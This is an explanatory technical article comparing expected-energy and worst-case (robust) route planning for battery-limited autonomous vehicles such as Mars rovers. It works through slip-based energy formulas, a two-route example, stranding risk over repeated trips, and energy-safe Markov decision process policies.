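# Robust versus expected-case planning for energy-limited autonomous vehicles in uncertain terrain

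## What does an energy-limited vehicle have to decide?

An energy-limited autonomous vehicle chooses its own route and runs on a battery that it can recharge only slowly along the way, or not at all. Planetary rovers and many off-road robots and drones are examples. Before the vehicle sets out, its planning software has to pick a route. The energy a route takes depends on conditions that nobody has measured, such as how loose the sand is, how steep the far side of a ridge is, or how hard the wind will blow against a drone. If the software underestimates the energy needed, the vehicle can be stranded, meaning that it runs out of usable energy before it reaches its goal, a charger or a safe place. This is especially serious for a Mars rover, because nobody can bring it a spare battery. If the software overestimates the energy needed, the vehicle may take a longer route or skip the trip when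 it had enough energy for the short route.

Planners, the programs that choose the route, handle this uncertainty differently. Some minimise the vehicle's expected energy use, and others budget for the difficult case. Both start from the same energy accounting.

### The energy account

A battery vehicle starts with a store of energy and may gain more from solar panels or a charger. It uses energy for driving and for a standing load that continues even when it is parked. *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025), from JPL, which built and operates the Mars rover Curiosity, lists a radio, cameras, ten science instruments and multiple heaters among the rover's power needs besides driving.

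A vehicle cannot plan to use all of its stored energy. Xiao and Whittaker (2014), in *Energy Considerations for Wheeled Mobile Robots Operating on a Single Battery Discharge*, point out that a battery pack never delivers quite all of its charge, and operators may protect a further minimum, for example to keep heaters running through a night. The usable energy is what remains after subtracting both amounts.

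Driving energy grows with distance and hardly changes with speed, while the energy used by the standing load grows with time. Xiao and Whittaker consider a 10 kg robot driving 2 km over ground whose resistance is 15% of the robot's weight. They assume that 30% of the drive energy goes into propelling the robot and that the electronics draw a constant 30 W. Driving then takes about 27 Wh. At 1 m/s without stops, the electronics take another 17 Wh. At 0.2 m/s they take 83 Wh, which makes the total two and a half times as large.

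Planetary rovers are at the far end of this scale. Opportunity averaged 0.43 metres an hour over its mission, including the time it stood still, and would take 4,651 hours to cover 2 km at that pace. Xiao and Whittaker estimate that over this distance driving would use 190 Wh and the standing load about 140,000 Wh. A delay can therefore matter more than a patch of heavy ground for a slow rover, while the ground usually matters more for a fast field robot.

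A vehicle that gains energy as it travels is limited in power as well as total energy. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Constrained Navigation for Planetary Rovers under Hybrid RTG-Solar Power*, model a rover with solar panels and a radioisotope generator, which turns heat from radioactive decay into a low, steady supply of electricity. Their planner keeps the rover's power draw within the available supply at each moment, and it can also keep consumption over the whole trip within the total supply. If no continuous drive meets these limits, the planner may add stops so that the generator can make up the shortfall. Stopping helps only when the supply exceeds the power the rover uses while stationary.

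### What a metre of driving costs

Two forces, rolling resistance and gravity, resist a vehicle climbing a slope at a steady speed. Rolling resistance comes from the energy the wheels lose deforming the ground and themselves, and engineers model it as proportional to the vehicle's weight. *Advancing Resource Extraction Systems in Martian Volcanic Terrain* (2025) adds the two forces for a Mars rover and estimates a rolling resistance coefficient of about 0.1 for volcanic ground.

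Loose ground adds slip, the fraction of wheel travel lost because the wheel turns faster than the vehicle advances. With slip and the losses in motors and gears included, a simple formula for driving energy is:

energy per metre = m g (C cos θ + sin θ) / (η (1 − s))

Here m g is the vehicle's weight, C the rolling resistance coefficient, θ the angle of the slope, s the slip, and η the share of the drive energy that becomes push against the ground. *Optimal Path Planning using CAMIS* (Sánchez-Ibáñez, Pérez-Del-Pulgar and colleagues, 2021) includes the division by 1 − s in its cost model for travel straight up or down a slope. The division is needed because slip makes the wheel rim travel farther than the vehicle. At a slip of 0.5, the rim travels two metres for every metre of progress, so the motor does twice the work for the same pull.

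The table applies the formula to the same 10 kg robot on Earth, with η at 0.3 (1 Wh is 3,600 J). The soft-ground coefficient of 0.30 is the lowest value that Sánchez-Ibáñez and colleagues simulated. The slip values come from wheel tests. *Terrain-Adaptive Grouser Wheel for Optimal Planetary Exploration* (Griffo and Nakka, 2026) reports 0.42 in loose sand, and *Spherical Planetary Robot for Rugged Terrain Traversal* (2017) gives 0.47 for a small robot on a 10° sandy slope under simulated lunar gravity.

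| Ground | C | Slope | Slip | Energy per metre | Multiple of firm, level ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, level | 0.15 | 0° | 0 | 49 J | 1.0 |
| Firm, uphill | 0.15 | 10° | 0 | 105 J | 2.1 |
| Soft, level | 0.30 | 0° | 0.42 | 169 J | 3.4 |
| Soft, uphill | 0.30 | 10° | 0.47 | 289 J | 5.9 |

These values come from more than one vehicle, so the rows illustrate how the factors multiply and are not predictions for a particular robot. They also leave out the standing load, which uses more energy per metre when the wheels slip because the vehicle moves more slowly. If the wheels turn at a steady 1 m/s, 30 W of electronics use 30 J per metre on firm ground and 57 J per metre at a slip of 0.47.

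As slip approaches 1, the energy used per metre grows without limit and the vehicle digs itself in. Wei and Isler (2022), in *Predicting Energy Consumption of Ground Robots On Uneven Terrains*, trained a neural network to predict energy use from height maps and left this case out, since a robot stuck in sand or mud drains its battery without moving. That is reasonable for training a predictor, but it means the predictions omit the outcome that uses the most energy.

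Slope and slip can also change which route is best. The slope term is negative downhill, so a route may take much more energy in one direction than in the other. Sánchez-Ibáñez and colleagues simulated a 50 m square of hills and craters with two slip models, one for wheels and one for tracks. The wheels slipped more as the ground steepened, and their lowest-energy paths went round the hills, while those for the tracks went over the top.

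### Why nobody knows the cost in advance

The arithmetic works well when someone has measured the ground's resistance. Xiao and Whittaker drove a 13 kg robot on the plastic runway of an athletic field, where they had measured a resistance coefficient of 0.07, and their range estimate came within about 2% of the actual distance. They warn that the method needs an accurate coefficient, and that an average may hide the variation in a real landscape.

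Overhead maps show the shape of the ground much better than they show what it is made of. The sharpest camera in Mars orbit resolves 25 cm per pixel (Lamarre and Kelly, 2018, *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy*), and operators have used orbital images to find fields of large ripples and steer around them. But whether a rover can cross a given ripple also depends on the ripple's material, which the rover cannot measure exactly and planners on Earth struggle to infer. Curiosity crossed the ripples at Dingo Gap but failed to cross those in Hidden Valley. Opportunity spent 38 Martian days stuck in the Purgatory dunes. In April 2009 its twin, Spirit, broke through a thin crust into loose soil and never got out.

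Small differences in soil can change how much a wheel slips and how much energy it uses. Griffo and Nakka prepared the same sand in a loose and a dense state, about 5% apart in bulk density, and ran a test wheel over both. With 20 mm grousers (the raised bars on a wheel's rim), slip was 0.42 in the loose sand and 0.37 in the dense. With 22 mm grousers, the drive energy was 9.26 J in the loose sand, nearly 50% more than the 6.26 J in the dense. Orbital photographs would not show the difference in density, and images from a camera on the vehicle's mast might well not show it either.

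A rover can easily measure slip once it is slipping, but predicting slip is harder. Curiosity's planners have relied on curves of slip against slope from tests on Earth, one for each broad type of ground. Lamarre and Kelly report that when researchers compared these curves with thousands of slip events Curiosity had recorded on Mars, they matched closely for most terrain but were far off for sand.

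A second robot can give a vehicle better information about the terrain ahead. In *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026), a scout robot measures soil strength, and a model uses the measurements to predict the wheel torque and slip of a following rover. Few missions have a second robot, however. More often the vehicle knows only the general terrain type and the elevation, as *Estimating Achievable Range of Ground Robots Operating on Single Battery Discharge* (Tiwari, Xiao and Chong, 2018) assumes. Learned predictors help, but they also make errors. The energy model in *Predicting Energy Consumption and Traversal Time of Ground Robots for Outdoor Navigation* (Eder and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2023) was off by about 11% on average in the area where it was trained and by 22% on mud in a new area.

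The amount of energy a vehicle collects is uncertain too. For a solar rover, it varies with the season, the dust in the air and the dust on the panels, which the wind sometimes blows off. The rover also uses more energy in the cold because its heaters have to work harder.

Errors in terrain estimates also tend not to cancel out over a route. If the sand in a dune field is looser than the planner assumed, it is probably looser all the way across, so every metre takes more energy than estimated. A long route over one type of uncertain terrain is therefore riskier than its length suggests.

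A common way to guard against surprises is to add a margin of energy or time to a plan's estimate, or to hold one back from its budget. JPL says Curiosity's engineers always pad their estimates of how long a day's activities will take. A fixed margin is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for which route crosses uncertain ground. Planners that represent the uncertainty explicitly can distinguish between routes, and they do so in two basic ways.

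### The expected-case planner and the robust planner

An expected-case planner picks the plan with the lowest average energy requirement. If plan p needs energy E(p, w) when the terrain is in condition w, and that condition has probability P(w), the planner chooses the p with the smallest sum Σ P(w) E(p, w) over all conditions. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of his textbook on planning, explains that this rule gives the best average result over many independent trials, provided there is enough data to estimate the probabilities reliably. The probabilities matter because they can determine which action is best. In his worked example, with three actions and three conditions, shifting probability from one condition to another changes the best action.

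A robust planner evaluates plans under the worst conditions in an uncertainty set, which is the range of terrain conditions it is meant to guard against. It needs no probabilities for those conditions. It can find the most energy each plan could need anywhere in the set and pick the plan with the lowest maximum, a rule that LaValle calls minimax and likens to Murphy's Law. Alternatively, it can reject every plan for which E(p, w) exceeds the usable energy under any w in the set, and it may then choose among the remaining plans on other grounds, such as time. *The cost of a feedback plan*, from the same textbook, defines a plan's worst-case cost as infinite if even one of its possible runs fails to reach the goal. Conditions outside the set have no influence on the choice of plan, so the result depends heavily on which conditions the designer includes.

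### A choice between two routes

Suppose a vehicle has 100 Wh of usable energy and two routes to its goal. The ground on Route A is firm with probability 0.8 and soft with probability 0.2. The trip takes 60 Wh on firm ground and 140 Wh on soft ground, and the vehicle does not know which it will meet when it sets out. On average, Route A takes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 140 = 76 Wh.

Route B is longer and runs over known ground. It needs between 84 and 92 Wh, with all values in that range equally likely, so 88 Wh on average. The figures for both routes include the standing load.

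The numbers are not extreme, since soft ground multiplies the energy needed for Route A by 2.3, less than the factor of 3.4 that the driving formula gave for soft, level ground.

Route B needs between 84 and 92 Wh. Route A needs 24 to 32 Wh less than Route B if its ground is firm, but exceeds the vehicle's energy limit by 40 Wh if its ground is soft.

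## How does a planner that minimises expected energy run out?

An expected-case planner sends the vehicle down Route A because that route uses 76 Wh on average, compared with 88 Wh for the alternative. On one trip in five, the ground is soft and the battery runs out before the vehicle reaches the goal. A better search algorithm would not help, because the usual one already finds the route with the lowest average energy use.

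### How the search works

The planner turns its map into a graph, a set of points with edges between them. On a grid map, each cell becomes a point with edges to its neighbours. The planner calculates the mean energy of driving along each edge from its length, slope and ground type, with a separate value for each direction of travel.

A shortest-path search then finds the route with the lowest total expected energy. Dijkstra's algorithm starts with a total of zero at the vehicle's position and keeps the lowest total found so far for every other point. At each step it takes the unfinished point with the lowest total, marks it finished, and checks whether travelling through it gives any neighbour a lower total. Once it has finished the goal, no route has a lower total. The A* variant adds an optimistic estimate of the energy still needed to reach the goal, so it examines fewer points in the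 wrong direction. *Energy-Efficient Path Planning with Multi-Location Object Pickup for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites several studies that use one of these two algorithms with energy as the quantity to minimise.

The search is fast because it finishes each point only once, and exact because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, even when the terms are correlated. Both algorithms assume that no edge has a negative weight, so a vehicle that recovers energy on descents needs a modified version.

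Suppose Route A consists of ten equal legs, each taking 6 Wh on firm ground and 14 Wh on soft ground, or 7.6 Wh on average. The mean total is 76 Wh whether the ground is the same from end to end, as in the example, or varies independently from leg to leg. The chance of stranding is 20% if the ground is the same throughout, but only about 0.6% if the legs vary independently, because the trip then exceeds 100 Wh only when at least six of the ten legs are soft. A planner can therefore work out the mean without knowing how the legs are related, but it needs that information to work out the risk.

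This exactness applies to choosing one fixed route in advance. A vehicle that changes its route as it learns about the ground may do better on average, but finding the best policy is much harder. *Path Planning for Minimizing the Expected Cost until Success* (2018) describes a shortcut in which the planner, at each step, replaces the uncertain edge costs with their means and takes the next step of the shortest path.

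Each edge cost also has to be the mean energy for that edge. If the slip s is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the factor 1/(1 − s) in the driving formula averages (1.11 + 3.33)/2 = 2.22. At the mean slip of 0.4, the factor is 1.67. A planner that puts the mean slip into the formula therefore underestimates the mean energy by a quarter.

### When the average is the right target

Minimising average energy use makes sense when no plausible trip can empty the battery. With 150 Wh of usable energy instead of 100, the vehicle could complete Route A even on soft ground, where the trip takes 140 Wh. Route A would then save 12 Wh a trip on average compared with Route B. Over 100 trips on varying ground, the good and bad trips even out, so Route A would use about 7,600 Wh and Route B about 8,800 Wh.

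Minimising average energy use is also reasonable when failure is easy to put right. Asghar, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-aware Resource Allocation for Multiple UAVs-UGVs Recharging Rendezvous*, point out that a drone about to run out of charge can land and wait for a person to collect it. Collecting it takes staff time, which their planner tries to save, but the drone can fly again. They report that earlier work on routing drones together with ground vehicles usually treats the drone's energy use as known in advance or uses its expected value.

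Newer drone planners still choose by predicted energy. *EAAE* (2026), a planner for drones exploring unknown spaces, computes a full trajectory to each candidate destination, predicts how much energy each would use, and picks the destination with the lowest prediction.

### Comparing an average with a limit

With 100 Wh of usable energy, a vehicle on Route A finishes with 40 Wh left on firm ground but falls 40 Wh short on soft ground. In the average, the surplus offsets the shortfall, but the vehicle cannot use one day's leftover energy to finish another day's trip.

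Comparing average energy use with the battery's capacity does not reveal the problem either. Route A's average of 76 Wh is 24 Wh below the 100 Wh capacity, but no actual trip on Route A uses 76 Wh. Many planners do not make even this check. Hu and colleagues found that few studies had built a limit on total energy into vehicle trajectory optimisation.

The mean also doesn't measure how widely the outcomes vary. *Maximizing Expected Utility for Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2010) gives the example of two edges with an average length of 1. One always has length 1, and the other has length 0.9 with probability 0.9 and length 1.9 with probability 0.1. An expected-case planner would rank them equally, and would choose the variable edge if it were even slightly shorter on average. The variable edge would exceed a budget of 1.5 one time in ten, while the constant edge never would.

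On Mars, the bad outcome may be a route that the rover cannot cross at all. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) describes a network of routes on the floor of Jezero Crater, where the shortest route cuts through Séítah, a region that may be impassable. If the rover is blocked there, it has to backtrack and take another route, using energy on the way in, on the way out and on the detour.

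The risk is higher still when a plan's average energy use equals the whole budget. With 88 Wh of usable energy, Route B would fail half the time, because its energy use is spread evenly around an average of 88 Wh. Any plan whose mean equals the budget fails about half the time if its outcomes are symmetric around the mean. If they are not, the failure rate can be higher or lower. For example, with a budget of 76 Wh, which is its mean, Route A would still fail only 20% of the time.

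### Risk over repeated trips

A vehicle that makes several trips faces the risk each time. If each trip fails with probability q, independently of the others, the vehicle completes all m trips with probability (1 − q)^m. The probability that it strands at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^m

For five trips on Route A this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance of failure per trip | 5 trips | 20 trips | 100 trips |
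|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |

*PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a drone that recharges on a ground vehicle between flights. The probability that the mission succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each flight succeeds. In the paper's simulations, missions failed in up to 90% of runs when another planner budgeted for the mean flight time.

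The formula assumes that the trips are independent. If all five trips cross the same sand in the same condition, either the vehicle strands on the first trip or all five succeed, so the chance of stranding stays at 20%. If the ground on different trips is similar but not identical, the chance lies between 20% and 67%.

The argument that good and bad trips even out also depends on the vehicle surviving to make them. At a 20% risk per trip, a vehicle completes four trips on average before it strands. A rover that nobody can rescue is therefore very unlikely to make the 100 trips over which Route A saves 1,200 Wh.

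### Expected energy and expected value

All of these problems come from averaging energy alone. A planner can instead maximise expected value, or expected utility, which counts a benefit for reaching the goal and a penalty for stranding. This method accounts for risk. Much of the criticism of "expected-case" planning applies to minimising expected energy and not to maximising expected value.

A planner that minimises expected energy penalises stranding only slightly. It counts a trip over soft ground on Route A as 140 Wh, as if the vehicle could finish the trip despite being 40 Wh short.

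If the operators treat a stranding as equivalent to using an extra 1,000 Wh, Route A's expected total is 76 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 276 Wh. Route B's is still 88 Wh, so the planner chooses Route B. If somebody is standing by to collect the vehicle, the penalty might be only 10 Wh. Route A's total is then 78 Wh, and the planner chooses it. The choice changes at a penalty of 60 Wh.

The choice of penalty matters. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) shows that the usual theory of minimising expected cost fails when every plan has some chance of reaching a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The expected cost of reaching the goal may then be infinite for every plan, so it cannot be used to rank them.

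They propose two solutions. The first sets a finite penalty for failure and lets the vehicle give up and accept the penalty whenever the expected cost of carrying on is at least as high. Without this option, a state with a small chance of success could look worse than a dead end. The second treats failure as infinitely bad, so the planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then breaks ties by choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost. In the example this selects Route B, which never needs more than 92 Wh. Kolobov and colleagues show that the two solutions lead to the same choice once the finite penalty is high enough.

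Maximising expected value does not always favour caution. *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2002), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, treats a Mars rover's daily plan as a problem of maximising expected value. An activity earns its reward only if its conditions hold and the rover still has energy when the activity ends.

In one worked example, a safe plan ends with a high-resolution photograph and always has a reward of 10. An ambitious plan ends with spectral images and has a reward of 0 at worst, 32 on average and 100 at best, so a planner that maximises expected reward would choose it. The example includes no penalty for failure beyond the lost reward, so it describes a failed observation much better than a lost rover.

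This approach takes much more computation. The planner has to track the remaining energy as well as the vehicle's position, because a place that is safe with 50 Wh in the battery may be a dead end with 5 Wh. Bresina and colleagues needed about 2.7 million states to find the best policy even for their very small example, and the number grows exponentially with the number of actions. A rover's daily plan has about a hundred actions, which helps explain why searching on mean energy remains attractive.

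### The idle Pathfinder rover

The same paper estimates that failed plans left Sojourner, the small rover that landed with Mars Pathfinder in 1997, idle for 40% to 75% of the time. Bresina and colleagues give no source or method for this figure, so it is a rough indication at best.

The estimate supports the argument that plans which do not allow for uncertainty work badly. It provides little evidence about minimising expected energy, because Sojourner's operators did not plan that way. *Increased Flexibility and Robustness of Mars Rovers* (Bresina, Golden and colleagues, 1999), an earlier paper from the same NASA centre, explains that Sojourner followed a fixed list of commands, each with a set time, with no alternatives for ordinary setbacks.

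Operators typically based such lists on worst-case estimates. These could also leave a rover idle, because it waited for the next set time whenever a task finished early. When a task took too long, the rover might cut it short, and sometimes it stopped everything except essential operations until a new plan arrived.

The idle time also left Sojourner delayed rather than stranded. *Autonomy*, a web page about technologies for Mars rovers, explains that after any failure Sojourner had to stop, wait for its next scheduled contact with Earth, and then wait for new commands. It lost hours or days but could then carry on. This is closer to the drone in the two-route example, which someone can collect, than to the rover, which runs out of energy for good.

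Evidence from a later rover, Curiosity, also suggests that lost time has many causes. For *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Gaines, Doran and colleagues interviewed scientists and engineers who worked on the rover. They mentioned data that arrived too late for the next day's plan, the short time available for decisions, and inaccurate predictions of how much power and time activities would need. They said the inaccurate predictions could restrict the rover's plans unnecessarily.

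## What does a planner that budgets for the worst ground give up?

A robust planner protects the vehicle against the worst condition in its uncertainty set, but it may use more energy on most trips and sometimes rejects a trip that would probably have succeeded. How much it gives up depends on whether it uses a hard constraint or a minimax objective, which are easy to confuse because both are based on the worst case.

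### A limit and a ranking

Under a hard constraint, the planner rejects every plan that could need more than the usable energy, then chooses among the rest by other criteria. Under a minimax objective, it picks the plan with the lowest worst-case energy use. That ranking doesn't depend on how much energy is usable, so the planner chooses the same route whether the battery is full or nearly empty.

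Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, show how to turn a minimax objective into a hard constraint. The planner adds a limit t, requires that the plan never needs more than t, and looks for the smallest t that some plan can meet:

minimise t, subject to E(p, w) ≤ t for every w in the uncertainty set

For the two routes, t is 92 Wh, the most energy that Route B can need. Minimax therefore finds the smallest battery that would guarantee the trip, while a hard constraint finds the plans that are sure to succeed with the actual battery. If any plan meets the hard constraint, the minimax plan does too.

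### Computing the worst case from ranges

Planners often describe uncertain ground by giving each leg of a route an interval of possible energy use. Each of Route A's ten legs would have an interval from 6 to 14 Wh. If each leg can take any value in its interval regardless of the others, the most energy a route can need is the sum of the upper ends. Dokka and Goerigk (2017) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* that finding the minimax route is then an ordinary shortest-path problem. The planner runs Dijkstra's algorithm with the upper ends in place of the means, so each leg of Route A counts as 14 Wh instead of 7.6.

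Planning for the worst ground is as fast as planning on averages, but it can be very cautious. Route A has a worst case of 140 Wh whether its ground is the same throughout or varies independently from leg to leg. If the legs vary independently, the chance that all ten are soft is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, but the planner still budgets for that case. Less conservative uncertainty sets avoid this by assuming that only some of the legs are soft at once.

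The problem gets harder if the set is a list of complete scenarios, such as "dry everywhere" and "wet everywhere". Dokka and Goerigk note that finding the minimax route is then NP-hard even with two scenarios, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps one total for each point on the map. With two scenarios, each partial route has two totals, and the route with the higher worst-case total halfway may have the lower one at the goal.

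When energy use is given as intervals, it is easy to check whether any route meets a hard battery limit. One search using the upper ends finds the route with the lowest worst-case energy use, and if that route exceeds the limit, every other route does too in its worst case. Finding the fastest route within the limit is harder. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) notes that finding the shortest path within a resource limit is NP-hard even when all the quantities are known, and gives a labelling algorithm for a more general version of the problem.

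A labelling algorithm may keep several partial routes to the same point. Suppose three partial routes reach a junction, one taking 10 minutes and up to 30 Wh, one taking 14 minutes and up to 20 Wh, and one taking 15 minutes and up to 25 Wh. The algorithm drops the 15-minute route because the 14-minute route takes less time and has a lower maximum energy use. It keeps the 10-minute route because it is the fastest, and the 14-minute route because it leaves more energy for the rest of the trip. On a large map, the number of partial routes to keep can grow very quickly.

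### The two routes with different batteries

The table shows what each rule does in the two-route example, with an uncertainty set that includes soft ground on Route A.

| Usable energy | Routes the hard constraint allows | Route minimax picks | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Wh | Neither | B | 80% | 75% |
| 100 Wh | B | B | 80% | 100% |
| 150 Wh | A and B | B | 100% | 100% |

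With 100 Wh, both rules choose Route B, which uses 12 Wh more than Route A on average but removes a 20% risk of stranding. The extra 12 Wh is the price of robustness, the performance given up to protect against bad cases.

With 150 Wh, the vehicle can finish either route, but a minimax planner still picks Route B, which uses 12 Wh more on average and is no safer. Both routes satisfy the hard constraint, so a planner that then minimises average energy takes Route A.

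Route B does leave more energy in the battery after a bad trip, at least 58 Wh compared with 10 Wh after Route A on soft ground. If the vehicle will need some of that energy, say 20 Wh to reach a charger, the operators can set it aside before planning. The usable energy is then 130 Wh, and the hard constraint correctly rejects Route A, which can use 140 Wh.

With 90 Wh, the hard constraint forbids both routes, because Route B can need 92 Wh. The vehicle stays where it is, although Route A would succeed 80% of the time and Route B 75%. Waiting for a fuller battery may well be right for a rover that nobody can rescue, but with a delivery robot that staff can fetch, the planner has given up a good chance of finishing the job.

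With 90 Wh available, minimax picks Route B, even though Route A is more likely to succeed. Route B falls short by at most 2 Wh, while Route A can fall short by 50 Wh. Choosing Route B makes sense if stopping just before the goal is nearly as good as arriving, but not if any shortfall loses the vehicle. The hard constraint counts both shortfalls as equal failures.

Minimax can also waste energy when plans tie. If another route needed between 70 and 92 Wh, its worst case would equal Route B's, and minimax would rank the two equally. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis. The planner first finds the best worst case, then, among the plans that achieve it, chooses the one that performs best in a typical condition.

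### The loss on city streets

Dokka and Goerigk measured the trade-off between average and worst-case performance on traffic data from Chicago. They recorded road speeds every 15 minutes for a day in March 2017 and built a network of 538 junctions and 1,308 road segments. They computed robust routes between 200 pairs of start and destination points using half of the observations, then tested the routes on all the observations. Routes planned with intervals performed best in the worst conditions, but their average travel times were poor.

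Robust routes can still be worthwhile where delays are common. In *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, Tong and Simoni (2025) simulated robots sharing pavements with pedestrians in central Stockholm. The robust routes, most of them minimax routes over uncertainty sets less conservative than full intervals, were more reliable than the conventional shortest path. The benefit was larger for wide, slow and cautious robots, and in bad weather or dense crowds.

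Both studies are about travel time in a city. They support the direction of the trade-off but do not show how large it would be for a battery vehicle on open ground.

### Guaranteeing that the battery never empties

A vehicle that can recharge on the way needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, rather than a fixed route. Researchers often compute policies with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made up of states (such as places on a map), the actions available in each state, and the probability of each outcome of an action.

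*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) adds a battery to the Markov decision process (MDP). In a consumption MDP, the battery has a limited capacity, each action uses a given amount of energy, and the vehicle recharges fully in certain reload states.

Their method computes, for each place, the least energy that guarantees the vehicle can reach a charger. It starts with 0 at the chargers and infinity everywhere else, and then repeatedly updates every other place s:

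need(s) = min over actions a of [energy used by a + max over outcomes t of need(t)]

The maximum makes this a worst-case rule, so an outcome with a probability of 0.1% counts as much as one with a probability of 90%. Once the values stop changing, the method discards any charger from which a full battery does not guarantee reaching a charger again. It then repeats the calculation with the remaining chargers until all of them are usable.

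*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A vehicle can store 20 units of energy. Each attempt to reach its target uses 5 units and succeeds half the time. After a failure, the vehicle needs 3 units to return to where it started and 2 more to reach the charger. It therefore makes an attempt only if it has at least 10 units left, and otherwise goes to recharge.

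Driving back from the charger takes 1 unit, so the vehicle arrives with 19 units and can make two attempts on each charge. It has a 75% chance of reaching the target per charge, and if it keeps trying, it reaches the target with probability 1 without ever running out of battery.

This policy protects the battery against every possible outcome but relies on chance to reach the target. If an opponent chose the outcomes, every attempt could fail, and no policy could guarantee success.

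The policy also depends on the current battery level. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014) explains why this matters for rovers. An older, similarly named model, the constrained MDP, limits consumption but leaves the battery level out of the state. This suits rovers poorly because a rover's energy use is random, it can read its own battery, and it should act differently when the battery is low.

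A consumption MDP handles this with a few energy thresholds for each place, which keeps the calculation small. In a model of Manhattan, Blahoudek and colleagues let an electric car's energy use on each street take one of three values. Their model had 7,378 states. With a battery capacity of 95, treating each battery level as a separate state would have taken 527,475. They also took at most seven minutes to solve a 160,000-state model of a Mars rover and a helicopter that recharges at the rover. The method is fast because it checks only whether the vehicle can stay safe and eventually reach its target. According to the 2021 paper, nobody knows a comparably fast method for calculating averages in these models.

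A safe policy that ignores averages can be extremely slow. In their 2021 paper, Blahoudek and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle in ocean currents, on a 20 by 20 grid with one charger and one target. Strong moves always worked but used much more energy than weak moves, which could let the vehicle drift. The basic policy guaranteed only that the vehicle would eventually arrive, and it broke ties between actions at random. It did not reach the target within 200 steps in any of 10,000 runs.

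Breaking ties in favour of the action most likely to make progress cut the average to 51 steps. Ignoring lucky outcomes with a probability below 0.3 when planning progress cut it to 20 steps, and raising that threshold to 0.5 cut it to 15. All of these policies guarantee that the battery never empties. Most of the delay therefore came from how the basic policy chose among safe actions, and the guarantee itself added much less. The best threshold depends on the environment, and at 0.5 the vehicle used the energy-intensive strong moves almost all the time.

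Later methods separate safety from performance more explicitly. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) computes a shield, a procedure that blocks any action that might eventually lead to an empty battery. A planner then chooses among the remaining actions to minimise expected cost. With 150 Wh in the two-route example, a shield would block neither route and the planner would take Route A.

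Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty*, add events with no known probability, such as a worker moving a warehouse robot off its route. Among policies guaranteed never to exhaust the battery, they look for the one with the highest chance of completing the task when such events hinder the robot.

### A certain photograph or uncertain spectra

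Caution can also reduce the scientific value of a rover's work. In the rover example from Bresina and colleagues, the main plan is to approach a target, dig into the soil, back away and take spectral images of the area, which earn a reward of 100. The rover can instead finish with a high-resolution photograph, which takes about five seconds and very little energy but earns a reward of only 10.

Bresina and colleagues consider a planner that assumes the drive will take more time and power than average. For a start at 13:45, this planner would choose a photograph worth a certain 10 points over a plan with spectral images worth 32 on average, giving up 22 points on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing. If the spectral images are that plan's only reward, it succeeds only about one time in three but still scores higher on average.

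The comparison leaves out another plan in the same paper, in which the rover takes a low-resolution panorama, uses onboard software to find rocks in it, and takes spectral images of those rocks. With 11 amp-hours of energy and a start between about 13:40 and 13:48, this plan has an expected reward of 55, and its duration varies relatively little. A cautious planner that considered it might have lost much less reward, so part of the loss from caution in this example may come from the short list of plans.

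The "worst case" that Bresina and colleagues describe is also fairly mild, at one or perhaps two standard deviations above the mean. If the drive's time and power follow a bell curve, about 16% of drives exceed the mean by more than one standard deviation and about 2% by more than two. Their criticism therefore applies even to a planner with a moderate margin, much like Curiosity's padded time estimates, which have drawbacks of their own. A planner that guarded against every possible outcome would give up more.

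### Ground with no worst case

On natural terrain, worst-case energy use often has no upper limit, because slip can come arbitrarily close to 1. The 10 kg robot on soft, level ground needs 169 J per metre at a slip of 0.42, 981 J at 0.9 and 9,810 J at 0.99.

If the uncertainty set includes wheels that dig in completely, every route over loose ground has infinite worst-case energy use. Minimax cannot rank these routes, and the hard constraint rejects all of them, so a vehicle surrounded by loose ground would never set out.

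Designers therefore have to choose where to cut off the uncertainty set, and neither data nor physics gives an obvious place. The intervals that Dokka and Goerigk used run from the lowest observed value to the highest. Such an interval can only widen as more data arrive, and it excludes anything more extreme than what has been observed. An interval based on the ground Spirit had already crossed would probably have left out the crust the rover broke through in 2009.

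A limit is also hard to calculate. *Predicting Energy Consumption of Ground Robots On Uneven Terrains* reports that models based on simple physical laws could not accurately predict energy use on uneven off-road ground. More generally, according to *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the main shortcomings of methods for keeping robots from running out of energy are that they lack formal guarantees or cope poorly with unstructured, uncertain environments.

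Setting a cut-off for the worst ground means judging which conditions are too unlikely to plan for, even though the robust planner itself uses no probabilities. According to Gorissen and colleagues, a basic assumption of robust optimisation is that decision makers are responsible for the consequences only when the actual conditions fall within the set they chose to plan for.

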